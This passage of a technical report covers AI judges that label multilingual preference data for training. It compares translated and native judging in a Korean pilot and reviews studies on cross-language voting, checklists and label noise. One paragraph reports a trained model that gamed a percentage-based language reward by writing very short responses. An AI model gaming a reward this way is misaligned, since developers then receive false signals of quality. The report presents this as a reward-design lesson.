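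The likely size of the difference is a more useful summary, and it ranges from about 0 to 8 percentage points in favour of pivot judging. The pilot is small. With this much disagreement between the routes, the developer would need about 830 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 4 points.

But the average also hides something that more pairs wouldn't reveal. Here are the same results, split by the marks that the two Korean speakers made in advance:

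| Pairs | Number | Only pivot right | Only native right | McNemar's test | More accurate route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-dependent | 100 | 6 | 15 | 3.86 | Native, by 9 points |
| Other | 300 | 36 | 11 | 13.30 | Pivot, by 8.3 points |
| All | 400 | 42 | 26 | 3.76 | Pivot, by 4 points |

Pivot judging is clearly better on the ordinary pairs. Native judging leads on the culture-dependent pairs, and the value of 3.86 is just above the significance threshold. But the formula is an approximation that is unreliable with as few as 21 pairs. An exact calculation treats them as 21 tosses of a fair coin and gives a 7.8 per cent chance of a split at least this uneven. The evidence that native judging is better on these pairs is therefore only suggestive.

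The evidence that culture matters when choosing a route is much stronger. Among the pairs that only one route judged correctly, pivot judging was right on 6 of the 21 culture-dependent pairs and 36 of the 47 others. If the kind of pair made no difference, a gap this large would appear only a few times in 10,000 pilots.

The overall average thus depends on the mix of pairs. Culture-dependent pairs make up a quarter of this pilot. If they made up more than about 48 per cent of the training data, native judging would be more accurate overall with the same judge and translator.

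Adding mixed judging raises the number of comparisons between routes from one to three. More comparisons mean more chances of a false alarm, so the developer should use a stricter significance level for each, such as 1.7 per cent. The same caution applies to unplanned splits of the data, such as by topic or prompt length.

### When the routes agree

A developer who already has labels from two routes might trust the ones that match. In the pilot, the routes give the same label for 332 pairs, and that label is correct for 300 of them (90.4 per cent). This is more accurate than either route alone, but less reassuring than it seems.

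If the routes made their mistakes independently, both would be right on 0.855 × 0.815 = 69.7 per cent of pairs and both wrong on 0.145 × 0.185 = 2.7 per cent, or about 11 of the 400. When the routes agreed on a label, it would be right 69.7 / (69.7 + 2.7) = 96 per cent of the time. In the pilot, however, both routes were wrong on 32 pairs.

This is to be expected because the same judge produced both sets of labels, and many of its mistakes don't depend on the language. Some pairs are also hard to judge in any language. Using a different model for each route might make the errors less alike, and the pilot can test this too.

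The developer can use the two sets of labels in several ways:

| Use of the labels | Pairs kept | Right labels | Accuracy | Pairs to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native labels only | 400 | 326 | 81.5% | 0 |
| Pivot labels only | 400 | 342 | 85.5% | 0 |
| Native for culture-dependent pairs, pivot for the rest | 400 | 351 | 87.8% | 0 |
| Drop the disagreements | 332 | 300 | 90.4% | 0 |
| Native speakers settle the disagreements | 400 | 368 | 92.0% | 68 |

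Dropping the disagreements takes little work and gives cleaner labels, but it removes 21 per cent of the culture-dependent pairs and 16 per cent of the others, including the pairs that could have corrected the judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the choice of pairs determines which of a judge's errors can influence the reward model.

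The accuracy in the last row is for reviewers who are always right, which is optimistic because these are the difficult pairs. If they are right 90 per cent of the time, accuracy is 90.3 per cent. At 75 per cent, they do no better than the rule in the third row, which also gets 51 of the 68 disagreements right and costs far less. A single hurried reviewer may therefore add nothing, so the budget is better spent on two reviewers, with a third for the pairs they can't agree on.

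The reviewers should read the Korean text before they see the translation or the judge's labels, and record why the routes disagreed. A translation error may come from a fault in the translator that also affects other pairs, while a real difference in meaning may require a local version of the principle.

In the earlier example of a training set with 1,000 Korean pairs, the routes would disagree on about 170, and one reader would need 14 hours to review them. About 80 of the 830 pairs on which the routes agree would still have wrong labels. Reviewing a random 100 of those 830 should uncover about ten of the errors, enough to show whether they share a cause. If most involve local facts, for example, the developer can add those facts to the principle and run the judge again.

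### Assigning principles to routes

The rule in the third row requires someone to mark every pair, which is slow for a whole training set. Sorting the principles is quicker because Huang and colleagues' constitution has only 75, and most will depend mainly on one kind of meaning.

To decide whether a principle can be judged in translation, the developer can ask what change to the response would reverse the label. In the wallet pair, the label depends on who gets to see the neighbour's card, which a sound translation preserves. Changing one Korean syllable would reverse the label in the pharmacy pair, and a translation usually drops that syllable.

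| The label depends on | Example of a principle | Route to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and their consequences | Choose the response that least invades privacy | Pivot if the judge reads the language poorly and the translator is good; otherwise mixed |
| The wording itself | Choose the response whose speech level fits the user's | Mixed or native |
| Local facts and customs | Choose the response most likely to get the user emergency help | Mixed or native, with the local facts in the prompt |
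| The language of the reply | Choose the response in the user's language | A language detector instead of a judge |

These are starting points, and a clear result in the pilot should override them. The break-even formula can also change the first row, because if a judge reads Korean almost as well as English, translation helps only when it introduces very few errors. If a principle depends on two kinds of meaning, such as "Choose the response that is most accurate and polite", the developer should split it and judge each part by the route that suits it.

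### Votes and second thoughts across languages

Three studies combine languages within a single judgement instead of choosing between finished labels. None of them applies a constitution. All three use tests that have either an objectively correct response or verdict, or human ratings of the text.

In *When Languages Disagree*, the judge translates an item into other languages and decides in each version whether the given answer is correct. The simplest way to combine the verdicts is a majority vote. The method that the paper proposes instead measures how many pairs of languages gave the same verdict. If the share is below 0.8, the judge receives all the earlier verdicts and its reasons for them, and decides again, for up to three rounds. These are the accuracies with a small Qwen model as the judge:

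| Test | One judgement | Vote across languages | Rethinking in one language | Rethinking across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Wino-X-MT | 49.0% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| XStoryCloze | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Belebele | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

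Half the answers in each test are correct, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Voting lowered the judge's accuracy to that level on XCOPA and Wino-X, and raised it by only about one point on the other tests. The researchers conclude that the separate verdicts are too noisy to combine by a simple vote. Bad translations may be part of the reason, because the judge did its own translating and XCOPA includes low-resource languages such as Quechua. How ties were handled when the number of votes was even could also matter.

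Rethinking across languages did best on all six tests, though the gain on Belebele over a plain vote was only 0.2 points. Some of the benefit comes from rethinking alone, since doing it in one language produced about 2 of the 4.7 points gained on XCOPA. Stronger judges also improved, with GPT-4.1 rising from 82.8 to 85.4 per cent on XCOPA.

Rethinking helped mainly when verdicts differed between languages. Where at least three-quarters of the language pairs matched, the first round of rethinking changed 5.7 per cent of verdicts and corrected 3.0 per cent, so it did almost as much harm as good. Where between half and three-quarters matched, it changed 18.1 per cent and corrected 11.9 per cent. (These comparisons assume that both figures are shares of all the items in the group.) A developer could therefore save money by using rethinking only on disagreements, then passing the unresolved ones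 to native speakers.

The judge's accuracy on XCOPA peaked at three rounds and then fell, while agreement between the languages kept rising. A developer who chose the number of rounds by agreement alone would therefore run too many.

### English checklists and reference answers

Another approach is to translate the responses only to help the judge decide what to look for. In *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025) first have a model outline the request and each response in English. The model then uses these outlines and English translations to write a checklist for each response. Finally, it uses the checklists and the untranslated request and responses to pick the better response. A translation error may make a checklist wrong, but the judge can still compare the checklist with the original text.

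With the same small Qwen model, accuracy rose from 64 to 77 per cent on reasoning questions in 11 languages and from 72 to 75 per cent on chat in seven languages. On literary translations, the correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.17 to 0.38.

English translation probably explains only part of the average gain of 13 points. Accuracy on the English reasoning questions, which needed no translation, rose by 10 points, from 67 to 77 per cent, so most of the average gain could come from having a checklist at all. The chat results were also uneven, rising from 66 to 77 per cent in Russian but falling from 75 to 60 per cent in German. Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy took the figures for the plain model from another paper, so differences in the prompts may also explain part of the gain.

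The method needs about eight model calls and three translations per pair. A developer with a fixed constitution could reduce this by writing one English checklist per principle. The privacy checklist might include "Who learns the person's address?" and "Does the response share more than the task needs?" Korean speakers could review each checklist once, whereas the current method generates a new one for every pair.

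*Gained in Translation* gives the judge an English reference solution to each problem. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then picks whichever of two responses in another language is closer in meaning to the reference. To test this, the researchers combined correct and incorrect reasoning with correct and incorrect final answers:

| Difference between the two responses | With the reference | Without it |
|---|---|---|
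| One has correct reasoning and a correct answer, the other has neither | 85.8% | 76.4% |
| Both answers are correct, but only one has correct reasoning | 77.2% | 81.1% |
| Both answers are wrong, but only one has correct reasoning | 59.9% | 46.5% |

The reference helped in two cases and hurt in the other. Perhaps the judge gave less weight to the earlier steps because both final answers matched the reference, though the researchers don't test this.

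The researchers also trained models with both versions of the judge. The model trained using the judge with the reference averaged 64.6 per cent on four tests, against 63.5 per cent for the other. This 1.1-point gain is small, given that the judge with the reference was 9 points more accurate in the simplest comparison. But the training also rewarded correct final answers directly, so the models learned only partly from the judge's labels.

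Many good responses can satisfy a principle about respect or privacy, unlike a mathematics problem, which has one right answer. A judge that looks for closeness to one English reference might therefore reject a better Korean response for being different, and might favour wording that sounds translated. For AI feedback, supplying only the facts that the judge may lack, such as Korea's emergency number, would be safer.

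### Turning the labels into training data

The two responses in a pair should be in the same language wherever possible, because a judge may otherwise prefer one language over the other. One group of researchers in the survey found while developing their prompts that judges tended to prefer English responses, even when the user had asked for another language. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* found no such tendency, so the developer can't assume that a judge has a language bias, or which language it would favor.

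Scores from pointwise judging need more care, because the same response can pass a shared threshold in Ukrainian and fail it in English. A simple correction is to subtract each language's average score. Suppose the same set of responses averages 3.7 in Hindi and 3.2 in English. A new Hindi response scoring 4.0 is 0.3 above the Hindi average, while a new English response scoring 3.8 is 0.6 above the English average. The English response therefore ranks higher after the correction, despite its lower raw score.

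The averages have to come from the same content in both languages. If the developer used the assistant's own responses and its Hindi really was worse, the subtraction would hide the weakness and let bad Hindi responses pass. Subtracting an average also can't fix a judge that misses flaws, because missed flaws change the ranking of the responses, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves that ranking as it was. Any adjustment or threshold that varies by language depends on identifying the language correctly.

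The developer can discourage the assistant from switching languages for a higher reward by adding a separate reward for answering in the user's language. In *Gained in Translation*, the model earned one point if a language classifier found that more than 70 per cent of the response was in the target language. The researchers chose a yes-or-no reward because, when they rewarded the exact percentage, the model learned to write very short responses that reached 100 per cent.

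Adding the judge's feedback to the other rewards raised average accuracy from 57.8 to 61.9 per cent, but the share of responses in the right language fell slightly, from 96.1 to 95.4 per cent. That drop is harmless in itself, but a developer should track this share for each language throughout training, because an average across 18 languages could hide a collapse in one of them.

### How much wrong labels matter

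No judge will label every pair correctly, so it matters how much the wrong labels harm training. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by training small models on preference pairs with known shares of wrong labels. They used a larger reward model both to supply the right labels and to measure how often the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's.

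When less than 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, each 10-point increase in wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong and did harm only at 50 per cent, when the labels were random.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports an even gentler decline. With 40 per cent of labels randomly reversed, the win rate after direct preference optimisation fell from 84.5 to 79.6 per cent on one dataset and from 60.3 to 55.5 on another.

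In the pilot, 14.5 per cent of pivot labels and 18.5 per cent of native labels are wrong. Both rates are low for AI feedback, for which Gao and colleagues list error rates between 15 and about 41 per cent. If the errors were random, switching routes would probably change the assistant trained on the labels very little.

Errors from translation or a misread rule are systematic. Suppose a training set has 10,000 pairs in ten languages, and in 50 of the Korean pairs the better response depends on speech level. Suppose also that a judge that always prefers the more formal response gets 45 of those 50 wrong. This adds 0.45 percentage points to the error rate of the whole set, but it means that 90 per cent of the labels the assistant learns Korean speech levels from are wrong.

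*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when human raters' circumstances push their choices in one direction, a reward model trained to predict their labels learns the slant too. Training the assistant on the reward model's scores can then make the slant more visible, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove it. The argument rests mostly on theory and on studies of other kinds of model, but it applies equally to labels from an AI judge.

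A result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to contradict this. Its reward models remained accurate when the researchers systematically shifted their training ratings. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 80.4 to 75.7 to 72.2 per cent as the researchers raised the share of random labels from 25 to 50 to 75 per cent. But the researchers describe the systematic shift as a calibration error, like that of a judge who is too generous to everything. Such an error can leave the better response ahead, whereas a judge who always picks the wrong speech level puts the worse response ahead.

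### Finding wrong labels during training

Some training methods look for wrong labels automatically. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives every label a starting weight of 1. It lowers the weight if the model being trained strongly disagrees with the label, and reverses the label if the weight reaches 0. In tests with 10 to 30 per cent of the original labels reversed, the win rate didn't fall as the share of wrong labels grew, and it was higher than with ordinary training on clean labels.

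Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect from one label per pair. Even if the method knows exactly how strongly people prefer one response, and half the labels have been reversed at random, its error rate can't be lower than

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Here d is the strength of the preference, measured as the log odds that a rater picks one response over the other. The limit is 5 per cent if 95 per cent of raters would pick the same response, and 27 per cent if only 73 per cent would (d = 1). A method can therefore catch a reversed label on an obvious pair, but catching one on a close pair requires a second opinion, such as a label from a native speaker.

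Detecting reversed labels is also imperfect in practice. When 20 per cent of labels were reversed, the method in *PLC-DPO* (2026) gave a reversed pair a higher warning score than an untouched pair 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

A multilingual developer should also be cautious because these methods use the model's own predictions to decide which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues' guarantees require the model's first fit to point in the right direction. If most Korean speech-level labels are wrong, the model will learn the wrong rule and the method won't flag them. If those labels are right but conflict with what the model has learned from English, the method might reverse them. Nobody seems to have tested either case. Until someone does, the developer should have a speaker of the language check flagged labels instead of letting the method reverse them.

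The pilot measures the labels but not what an assistant learns from them. To test that before a full run, the developer can train two small assistants on the same Korean pairs, one with pivot labels and one with the combined and reviewed labels, and ask Korean speakers to compare their answers without knowing which assistant wrote which. An AI judge shouldn't make this comparison alone, since the judge in Whitehouse and colleagues' study rated the improvement more than twice as large as people did. A language detector and a count of answer length would also help catch faults. For example, the models that Yang and colleagues trained on pivot labels wrote longer answers without improving their quality.
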